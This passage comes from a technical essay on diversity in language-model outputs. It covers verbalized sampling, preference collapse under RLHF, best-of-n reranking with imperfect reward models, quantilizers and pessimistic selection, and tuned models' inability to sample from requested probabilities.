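The creative tests used poems, stories and jokes. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers, as a percentage. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality. The figures for creative writing are averages of the published results for nine or ten models. A separate test used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state", and measured the share of the valid answers that a model produced in 100 attempts.

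| Task and measure | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: diversity | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: quality | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: diversity | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Short questions: valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
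| Short questions: answers that were correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. A list without probabilities achieves about 85 per cent of the improvement for jokes and 95 per cent for the short questions, but only around 60 to 65 per cent for stories and poems. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they scored pairs of jokes 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly all of that gain seems to have come from adding the probabilities.

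These scores are less informative about what different users would receive. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, using 30 separate requests for the single-answer method but only six lists of five for the list method. They counted every answer in each list instead of drawing one. A model that returned the same five jokes in every list would still look varied, because only 75 of the 435 pairs of answers would be identical. If a service drew one joke from each list, all its users would receive one of the same five jokes.

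In one experiment that did draw from the list, one model played a person and another tried to persuade it to donate to charity. At each turn, the model playing the person wrote several possible replies and a program picked one. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting donations with those in 200 real conversations. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where zero is a perfect match. The average gap was 0.39 with single replies and 0.29 with plain lists. It was 0.25 when the program picked among five replies in proportion to their stated probabilities, and 0.20 when the model decided how many replies to write and the program picked one with equal probability. Ignoring the stated probabilities gave the closer match, though the number of replies also differed. A much smaller model trained on real conversations had a gap of only 0.12.

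The effects on accuracy and safety were small. The top answer was right on 31.0 per cent of 300 factual questions with ordinary prompting and 32.9 per cent with verbalized sampling. Across six models and 353 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 98.2 to 97.5 per cent. Quality fell more in weaker models. The score for GPT-4.1 mini's stories dropped from 50.1 to 43.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 66. Writing five answers also takes more time and computation than writing one.

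The later paper *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did no better than a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.4 per cent coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8 per cent with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3 and 77.6 per cent for the original verbalized sampling prompt. The two prompts also differed in format. When the format was the same, adding probabilities raised coverage by one to six points in three comparisons and lowered it by nearly six in the fourth. For questions with short answers, a developer may as well ask for a plain list.

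### When 60 per cent prefer coffee

In the examples so far, the answers were equally good, and the raters were mistaken to favour one. Suppose instead that a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60 per cent of raters prefer "coffee" while 40 per cent prefer "tea". Should the model suggest coffee every time, or 60 per cent of the time?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should suggest coffee 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of raters prefer it, and show that standard training usually produces a different share. Under the standard reward model, a 60–40 vote corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimal policy's odds of suggesting coffee over tea are then the reference model's odds times 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table gives the share of suggestions that would be tea.

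| Reference model, coffee : tea | Tea at β = 1 | Tea at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 90 : 10 | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 : 90 | 86% | 13.5% |

Only one of the six cases matches the vote. A low β exaggerates the majority's preference, and an uneven reference model can exaggerate or reverse it. Xiao and colleagues focus on the uneven reference model. If it gives an answer almost no probability, the trained policy may do the same even when many people prefer that answer. They call this preference collapse. It can happen even with a perfect reward model, and they show that replacing the KL penalty with other common divergence measures does not prevent it.

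To see how often reference models strongly favor one answer over another, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are the cause. Ten extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, make an answer about a thousand times less probable. The probability of one exact wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model expresses the opinion behind it.

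### Training a policy to match the vote

Xiao and colleagues define a preference-matching policy as one that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R(y)). For coffee and tea, this is 60 and 40 per cent. To find a training objective with this optimum, they add an unknown bonus B, which depends on the answer's probability π, to the reward. Training then maximizes the sum over all answers of

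π(y) × [ R(y) + B(π(y)) ]

At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so R + B(π) + πB′(π) must be the same for every answer. In a matching policy, R equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

B(π) + πB′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πB(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

B(π) = −log π + C + D/π

The constants C and D make no difference because each adds the same amount to the total for every policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy, so the objective is average reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy. This is equivalent to the usual KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability.

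This works for two drinks but badly for free text, because almost every possible string of tokens is meaningless and the policy has to give each one some probability. OPT-1.3B trained this way stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers that are probable enough under the reference model, and keep the usual KL penalty for the rest.

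Both models were trained on a public dataset of human preferences, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. For pairs of generated answers, the KL divergence was measured between the policy's split of probability and the reward model's. These results are for Llama-2-7B at β = 1. A lower cutoff extends the bonus to more answers.

| Training | Divergence from the reward model's preferences | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
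|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Matching, cutoff 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Matching, cutoff 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Matching, cutoff 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The best cutoff reduced the divergence by about 29 per cent, to 1.57, and for OPT-1.3B by 41 per cent, from 1.16 to 0.68. But 1.57 is still far from a match. On a question with a 60–40 preference split, a policy that always gave the favoured answer would have a divergence of only 0.51. The answers also became more than twice as long, perhaps because every extra token adds to −log π and so to the bonus. Most awkwardly, entropy fell even though the method rewards it. The experiments give some support to the claim that training can move a policy towards the reward model's preferences, but they don't suggest that its answers will become more varied.

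Exact matching has two other drawbacks. It keeps weak answers, so a matching policy would suggest Cat 17 per cent of the time with the original kitten scores. Like MARA, it also favors opinions that can be worded in more ways.

### Two readings of a split vote

The case for matching assumes that the vote reflects a real difference in preferences, as when some people like coffee and others like tea. A 60–40 vote could also come from raters who were all trying to identify the same better answer and got it wrong 40 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37 and 23 per cent from two earlier studies with trained raters, but a disagreement rate alone is consistent with either explanation. They call for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer, so someone has to decide which prompts those are.

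If the disagreement is noise, always giving the majority's choice is clearly better than sampling in proportion to the votes. When 60 per cent of a large group of raters pick A and their errors are independent, A is almost certainly better, so sampling would give 40 per cent of users the worse answer.

Even when users' preferences really differ, sampling can satisfy fewer people than always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60 per cent of users want coffee, 40 per cent want tea, and the system cannot tell who wants which. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 60 per cent of them. Suggesting each drink in proportion to its popularity satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. A developer who wants to please as many people as possible with one answer should choose the majority's favorite.

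The argument for proportional sampling has to rest on how it distributes unwanted suggestions among users. Under the majority rule, the 40 per cent of users who prefer tea never get the suggestion they want. With sampling, they get it 40 per cent of the time, and coffee drinkers get theirs 60 per cent of the time. That seems fairer when people use a system repeatedly, or when millions of identical answers would hide a minority taste. If the system can offer both drinks or ask which the user prefers, it should do that instead of choosing at random.

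Sometimes the user needs to know how preferences are split. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90–10 preference and a 20–80 preference call for different menus. One random draw would be useless to the chain, but stating the split would be far more helpful. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that stating the split may also be easier for a model than sampling from it, which matters for survey simulation.

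Repeated ratings could help separate the two explanations for a 60–40 split. If each judgment is an independent, error-prone guess, a rater who sees the same pair twice will make the same choice only 52 per cent of the time, whereas nearly all raters will repeat their choice if they have stable tastes. One vote from each person gives 60–40 in both cases, so a reward model trained on pooled single votes cannot reflect the difference.

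Raters who share a bias would pass this test even if their tastes did not differ. In HelpSteer, a moderately more typical answer won about 59 per cent of the time against an equally correct one, which is enough to produce almost all of a 60–40 vote. If the answers differ only in familiarity, always picking the majority's choice turns a slight bias into a fixed choice, while sampling in proportion to the votes keeps the bias at its original size. Picking each answer with equal probability would remove the bias, but only a separate measure of quality could justify treating the two answers as tied.

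## Picking among several drafts with a reward model

Biases in human ratings usually reach users indirectly, through training. Best-of-n applies the reward model's scores directly, by returning the highest-scoring of n drafts.

Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts can remove variety from short answers as thoroughly as training with a very low β. Suppose the policy suggests Ash with a probability of 0.40, Pebble 0.30 and Misty 0.25, and the reward model scores Ash highest by 0.01. Because of that lead alone, best-of-16 returns Ash whenever it appears among the 16 drafts, which happens 99.97 per cent of the time. Longer drafts nearly always differ in wording, so the winning text changes from one request to the next, but any bias in the reward model still affects every choice.

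### How much the top score overstates quality

Suppose 16 drafts are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The draft with the highest error wins. The highest of 16 such errors averages 1.77σ, so the top score overstates the draft's quality by that much on average. The average overstatement is 0.56σ for two drafts, 2.3σ for 64 and 3.2σ for 1,000. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the related term "winner's curse", which comes from auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

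With a scoring error (σ) of 0.03, the scores of 16 equally good drafts spread over about 0.11 from highest to lowest, or about 3.5σ. A system that counted only drafts within 0.03 of the top score as tied would usually discard most of the 16.

An inflated score does not by itself harm the user. To see what best-of-n gains or loses, let the drafts' true quality also vary, with standard deviation s. For normal distributions, multiplying the difference between a draft's score and the average score by s²/(s² + σ²) gives the amount by which its expected quality is above average. The rest of the difference is error. The table gives the results for 16 drafts when σ is 0.03.

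| True spread between drafts, s | Real gain over a random draft | Overstatement by the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.169 | 0.015 |
| 0.03 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.053 |

When the true spread is 0.01, nine tenths of the winner's apparent lead is error, but the winner is still slightly better on average than a random draft. With errors of this kind, best-of-n never does worse on average than a random choice, and extra drafts always help a little. It can do harm only if the errors are of a different kind.

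### When some scores are less reliable than others

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change which draft scores highest. Disagreement about the gap between two drafts' scores matters more for reranking.

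Banerjee and Gopalan also describe a case with three options in which the worst has the highest estimated reward because its estimate is the least certain. Suppose drafts for a prompt have an average quality of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Draft A scores 0.92 with a typical error of 0.10, and draft B scores 0.90 with a typical error of 0.02. By the formula above, A's expected quality is 0.82 and B's is 0.89, so the system should return B. Correcting the scores and then picking the top one works better here than an even draw, which would return A half the time.

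They apply the same idea to training, penalizing the policy more for moving probability towards answers with uncertain scores. In a simulation with 1,000 options whose error variances ranged from 3 to 100, this cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 and left the average at about 4.64. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14. Knowing the size of the errors therefore helps mainly when some answers have much larger errors than others.

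### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

A good reward model should give equally good answers nearly equal scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this called Ties. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct answers and several wrong ones. The researchers wrote the prompts with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

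The Ties score is a weighted combination of two parts:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one.
2. The margin between the correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

The kitten scores would pass both parts, because the three good names score within 0.02 of each other and the lowest scores 0.48 above Cat.

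Malik and colleagues list 21 leading reward models, including general chat models used as judges. Their Ties scores range from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. The table shows five of these models.

| Reward model | Average over all six parts of the benchmark | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
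| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

Ties has only 102 prompts, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, and newer reward models may do better. But the model with the best overall average is well behind the leader on Ties, so a developer can't assume that a generally accurate reward model handles ties well. The training data also has a large effect. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 after training on one collection of preferences, 56.0 after training on another and 87.6 after training on both.

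These results are a good reason to distrust small gaps in reward scores, since leading reward models still lose points on questions as simple as naming a color. Even with a reward model that has a high Ties score, best-of-n can favor one of several equally good answers. If the model always scores red 0.01 above green, for example, it can still pass the test, but best-of-n will return red to everyone.

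Passing is not enough for a softmax draw either, because the developer needs to know how many times larger the margin is than the spread. Suppose the margin is barely larger than the spread, and the developer sets the temperature so that the best correct answer is twice as likely as the lowest-scoring correct one. The best wrong answer is then about half as likely as the lowest-scoring correct one, which is far too often. If the margin were ten times the spread, it would be about a thousandth as likely.

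### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the damage from scoring errors without assuming anything about them. It starts from a base distribution that the developer considers reasonably safe, which for a reranker could be the policy itself. It ranks the possible answers by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities.

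Let p(y) be the base probability of answer y, π(y) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(y) the harm it would do, which is never negative. The quantilizer divides the probability of each answer it keeps by q and gives the others zero. No answer therefore becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before, and

expected harm = sum of π(y) c(y) ≤ sum of ( p(y)/q ) c(y) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base

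With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the base's. If the base gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, the quantilizer gives one at most once in 100,000, even if the reward model ranks every dangerous answer at the top. The bound is much less useful when the base is less safe, since up to half of the quantilizer's answers could be harmful if one in 20 of the base's answers is.

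A system can do the same with a limited number of drafts by drawing n of them and picking at random among the k highest-scoring. Each draft then has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so the expected harm is at most n/k times the base's. Drawing 100 drafts and picking among the top ten gives the same factor of ten.

Best-of-n is the case where k is 1, so its expected harm is at most n times the base's. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the quantilizer's answers score higher, averaging the 95th percentile of the base's scores compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-n would need 19 drafts to match that average, which would raise the limit on expected harm from 10 to 19 times the base's.

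A quantilizer does not necessarily preserve variety. If the base gives each of the four kitten names a probability of 0.25, the top tenth of the probability belongs entirely to Ash, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always returns Ash. Only q = 0.75 gives an even draw among the three good names. The right q depends on how many good answers there are, which varies from prompt to prompt.

### Soft and pessimistic selection

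With a very large number of drafts, soft best-of-n (the softmax draw among scored drafts) approaches the policy that training with a KL penalty would ideally reach, with the softmax temperature in place of β. A developer can therefore try different values of β without retraining. If the temperature is too low, the exponential magnifies tiny gaps between scores, as it does when β is too low in training.

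Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that randomizes the number of drafts. The system adds one to a draw from a Poisson distribution, generates that many drafts and returns the one with the highest score. When the scores are converted to percentiles, the result is close to the same ideal policy, and the KL divergence differs by at most 0.007 at an equal average score. Best-of-Poisson is easier to tune than soft best-of-n because it has one setting instead of two.

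Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the exponential with a straight line. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N drafts and score each one.
2. Give each draft the weight (r − λ)/β, where r is its score, or zero if that would be negative. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through drafts one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

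This approximates the best policy under a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare answers common. The table compares it with a softmax for the kitten names, assuming the base model gives each name the same probability.

| Rule | Ash | Pebble | Misty | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.331 | 0.300 | 0.002 |
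| Pessimistic, β = 0.1 | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | about 10⁻²² |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.01 | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule works well for near-ties. It excludes Cat and treats the good names almost equally, since a gap of 0.01 changes a name's probability by only 0.025. No name is more than 1.43 times as probable as under the base, so by the quantilizer's argument, the expected harm is at most 1.43 times the base's. But a developer who sets β too low gets Ash every time, as with best-of-n.

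### When more drafts make the answer worse

The worst case for best-of-n is much worse than the optimizer's curse. Huang and colleagues measure how far its expected quality falls short of a good comparison policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound is

C/N + √N × ε

C is larger when the base model rarely gives the kind of answer that the comparison policy gives, and ε is the typical size of the scoring error on the base model's answers. With more drafts, the first term shrinks because a good draft is easier to find, but the second grows because a draft with a badly inflated score is also easier to find. The second term follows from the fact that best-of-n makes no answer more than N times as probable as it was under the base model. The average squared error on the returned draft is therefore at most N times the base model's, and the typical error is at most √N times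 as large.

For 16 drafts, the typical error on the winner could therefore be up to 4ε, compared with an average overstatement of 1.8ε for normal errors. For 1,000 drafts, the figures are 32ε and 3.2ε. The error reaches the higher figure only if the reward model is usually accurate but gives a few rare, bad answers very high scores. A large batch will probably include one of these answers, even though a single draft almost never would.

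With a well-chosen β, the pessimistic rule's shortfall is proportional to ε, which Huang and colleagues prove is the best possible up to a constant. For any fixed β, the guarantee also stops depending on N once N is large enough. Best-of-n with the ideal number of drafts can only guarantee a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), which is about ten times larger at ε = 0.001, ignoring constants.

A toy example from Khalaf and colleagues shows the decline in quality. The reward model's score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). It rises with the score until about 0.92 and then falls to zero. The true reward is scaled to a maximum of 1, and its average under best-of-n is

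33.97 × n / [ (n + 12)(n + 13) ]

The table applies this formula and adds the results of the other rules for the same example.

| Rule | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| One draft | 0.19 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-12 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.37 |
| Best-of-256 | 0.12 |
| Soft best-of-n, very many drafts, best temperature | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.16 |

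With more than 156 drafts, best-of-n does worse than no selection. Soft best-of-n recovers nearly all the loss, but so does drawing only 12 drafts, which takes far less compute. The quantilizer does best at q = 0.1, because its range happens to cover the scores where the true reward is highest, and does badly at q = 0.01. Every rule in the table needs a well-chosen setting, and choosing one requires some knowledge of the true reward.

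HedgeTune, the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, uses a sample of answers that each have a reward-model score and a more trustworthy score, perhaps from a larger model. It then searches for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. They justify the search with a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows.

That theorem is too strong. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.63 with three drafts, 0.29 with 25 and 0.63 again with 100, and it keeps rising after that. A developer who sees quality fall between 3 and 25 drafts therefore can't be sure it will keep falling.

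Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the reward model's score equal to the true reward except among the top 5 to 20 per cent of summaries, where they reversed the order. They then measured the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10 per cent better than a random one. With the top 5 per cent reversed and roughly 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-n at its best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n on this measure by about 10 per cent. The test shows that softer selection can correct for this kind of error, but not how often real reward models make it, because the researchers introduced the error on purpose.

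A second experiment used reward models with real training errors. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and the larger model's scores were treated as the true ones. In the runs where best-of-n first improved and then declined, a tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak without the later decline. In runs where higher scores from the small model went with lower true scores throughout, returning a random draft worked best.

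### The case for the top draft

Choosing among the drafts completely at random would lose any improvement of best-of-n over a single draft, which can be large with a good scorer. Huang and colleagues measured this improvement on mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and 8,192 drafts per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draft on GSM8K, a set of elementary school problems, and MATH, a harder set. The stated uncertainties are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH.

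| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-n gave worse GSM8K answers than no selection. With LLAMA-RM, best-of-n did as well as the pessimistic rule on both sets, even after thousands of drafts. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but did not tune the number of drafts for best-of-n.

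Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the theory in the earlier paper, which Block also worked on, underrates best-of-n. They note that in that paper's experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen number of drafts mostly matched or beat the pessimistic rule in either accuracy or compute use. They also object to judging a reward model by its squared error, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would change the squared error without changing which draft best-of-n picks.

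They instead measure the win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats another draft from the policy, with ties counting as half a win. If the reward model orders pairs of typical drafts accurately, best-of-n with the right number of drafts is optimal on this measure up to constants, and the pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse than their alternative. Too many drafts can still lower the win rate. Their alternative avoids this by penalizing a policy for making any answer more than M times as likely as it was originally. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never exceeds that limit, so it would incur no penalty.

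The argument from order is good because soft and pessimistic selection both depend on the size of the gaps between scores, and a standard reward model's gaps indicate only how likely a person is to prefer one answer. But the win rate is a poor guide to near-ties. It counts a draft that is better by 0.001 the same as one that is better by 0.5, so a rule can be optimal on this measure by selecting for differences that no user would notice.

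Malik and colleagues provide more evidence that a good scorer helps. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 drafts on seven sets of tasks, and a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the quality of its choices (0.87). Scores on the benchmark's Ties section correlated less strongly, probably because few tasks in the seven sets have many equally good answers. The researchers deliberately used drafts from a fairly weak model. With stronger models, more of the 16 drafts were correct, and the choice of reward model made less difference. As policies improve, more prompts of this difficulty are likely to produce tied drafts.

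Whether to take the top draft therefore depends on how much of the variation in scores reflects quality. A second reward model, trained independently, gives a rough way to test this. If the two models' errors are independent and similar in size, the correlation between their scores for the same drafts estimates s²/(s² + σ²), the share of the variation that reflects quality. In the table for 16 drafts, this share is 0.92 when the true spread is 0.10, but only 0.10 when the true spread is 0.01. Reward models can share a bias, such as a preference for typical text, and the test would count that bias as quality, so only a low correlation is clear evidence of how much the scores reflect quality.

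When the correlation is low, picking uniformly at random among the drafts that pass any essential checks loses very little. In the example with a true spread of 0.01, the average loss is 0.006, which a user who wants fresh ideas would probably accept. When the correlation is high and a sample of trusted ratings shows that quality keeps rising up to the number of drafts in use, picking at random loses a real improvement, as it would on the MATH problems with LLAMA-RM. If the trusted ratings show quality falling among the highest scores, the system should draw fewer drafts or use a softer rule, even for a question with only one right answer.

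## Asking a trained model to choose at random

When a reranker picks at random from several drafts, a program makes the random choice. A user can instead ask the model itself to choose at random, for example by telling it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time. The request then specifies the correct probabilities, so nobody has to judge whether the answers are tied.

A language model needs no randomness of its own to choose at random. If it gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3, the decoder picks one at random using those probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested whether trained models provide such probabilities. They mainly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, at temperature 1.0, with 200 separate requests for each task.

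When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of requests and gave only 15 different numbers. Fair draws would give about 87 different numbers over the same number of requests. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 about half the time. The next table shows the results when the request specified the probabilities.

| Requested probabilities | Answers |
|---|---|
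| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| Each number from 1 to 5 at 20% | One number 94% of the time |
| Always 5 | 5 every time |

A fair 70/30 draw would produce 200 As in a row about once in 10³¹ attempts. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, GPT-4o answered B every time. The percentages therefore affected only which single answer the model gave. Sampling at temperature 1 produced the same result as greedy selection.

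### Why a higher temperature does not help

A temperature of T divides the gap between two options' log-probabilities by T. A 70/30 split means odds of 7 to 3, so the temperature that produces it is

T = gap / ln(7/3) = gap / 0.847

A gap of 14 nats (units of natural logarithm) therefore requires a temperature of about 16.5, and the 14.75-nat gap that Jang and colleagues measured requires about 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, at which the measured gap would let B appear only about once in 1,600 answers.

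| Requested probabilities | Gap between the top two options, in nats | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 14.75 | 17 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 | 7 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | more than 16 | more than 55 |
| 50%, 50% | 9.21 | none |

No single temperature would work for all four requests, and no finite temperature can make two unequal probabilities exactly equal. High temperatures also raise the probability of every other token. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a typical one is 30 nats below the most likely one. At a temperature of 17.4, the decoder would pick A or B about once in 12,000 draws, and the rest of the time it would output an irrelevant token.

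Asking for a 70/30 split made the probabilities more lopsided, since the gap between A and B was only 6.5 nats before the researchers added the percentages to the prompt. For comparison, in the formula for the ideal policy, a reward difference of 0.015 at β = 0.001 shifts the log-odds by 15 nats. It is unknown whether GPT-4o's gap arose this way.

### Which training stages cause it

To compare models, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each model's answer frequencies and the requested probabilities, averaged over five targets. A perfect sampler would score about 0.04 because frequencies in 200 draws vary by chance. A model that always gave the most probable answer would score 0.54.

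They followed OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its successive training stages.

| Training so far | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning added | 0.321 |
| DPO added | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers added | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, while reinforcement learning added only 0.03. Each stage started from the result of the previous one, so these figures do not show how much damage a stage would do by itself.

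The distance also rose in three other families, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's final score is exactly what a model would get if it always gave the most probable answer. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reward cannot be the only cause of the collapse.

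The base models in these family comparisons saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models did not, which weakens the comparisons. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they kept the prompt the same and added different fractions of tuning's weight changes to the base model. Qwen's distance rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. Most of the effect thus comes from the weights, although the prompt format probably accounts for some of the original gap. Further pretraining on code and other text without instructions did not increase the distance.

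The conclusion that a trained model cannot sample is a little too strong. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target. But when asked to flip a fair coin, it gave one side about 91 per cent of the time, so its success at 70/30 may have been a coincidence.

If the supervised fine-tuning examples include few requests for a random choice, or always answer them the same way, the model has little chance to learn the right proportions. Rewarding answers one at a time doesn't help either, because every mixture of A and B earns the same reward, as with the two primes. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers for matching the requested probabilities, but did not test this.

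### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o came much closer to the target distribution when they asked for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves, than when they asked for one draw per request. The average distance from the target was 0.03 for the list and the probabilities. It was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the eight single-draw prompts, which included prompts that warned about the bias, gave examples or spelled out a sampling procedure.

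In the sampling procedure, GPT-4o was prompted to pick a number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied the rule correctly in all 200 attempts, but it always answered A because its values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65.

These tests make describing a distribution look easier than it is, because the prompt contained the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. The lists were also not random. Across ten requests, the model gave the 20 items in almost the same order, and its coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. A user who took the first item from each list would keep getting the same answer.

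In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran statistical tests on 11 models across 15 distributions. When the models generated each number in a separate request, ten of them failed on every distribution. When they generated many numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was only 7 per cent. The paper also found that, as a practical consequence, models writing multiple-choice questions failed to spread the correct answers evenly across the answer positions.

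The dependable method is to have the model list the options or state their probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, and have a program pick one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers by running code or working through a random-number algorithm step by step, but that this takes a lot of computation when a task needs many draws. The program needs a different seed, or starting number, each time. If the model writes code with a fixed seed, as programmers often do, every user gets the same result.

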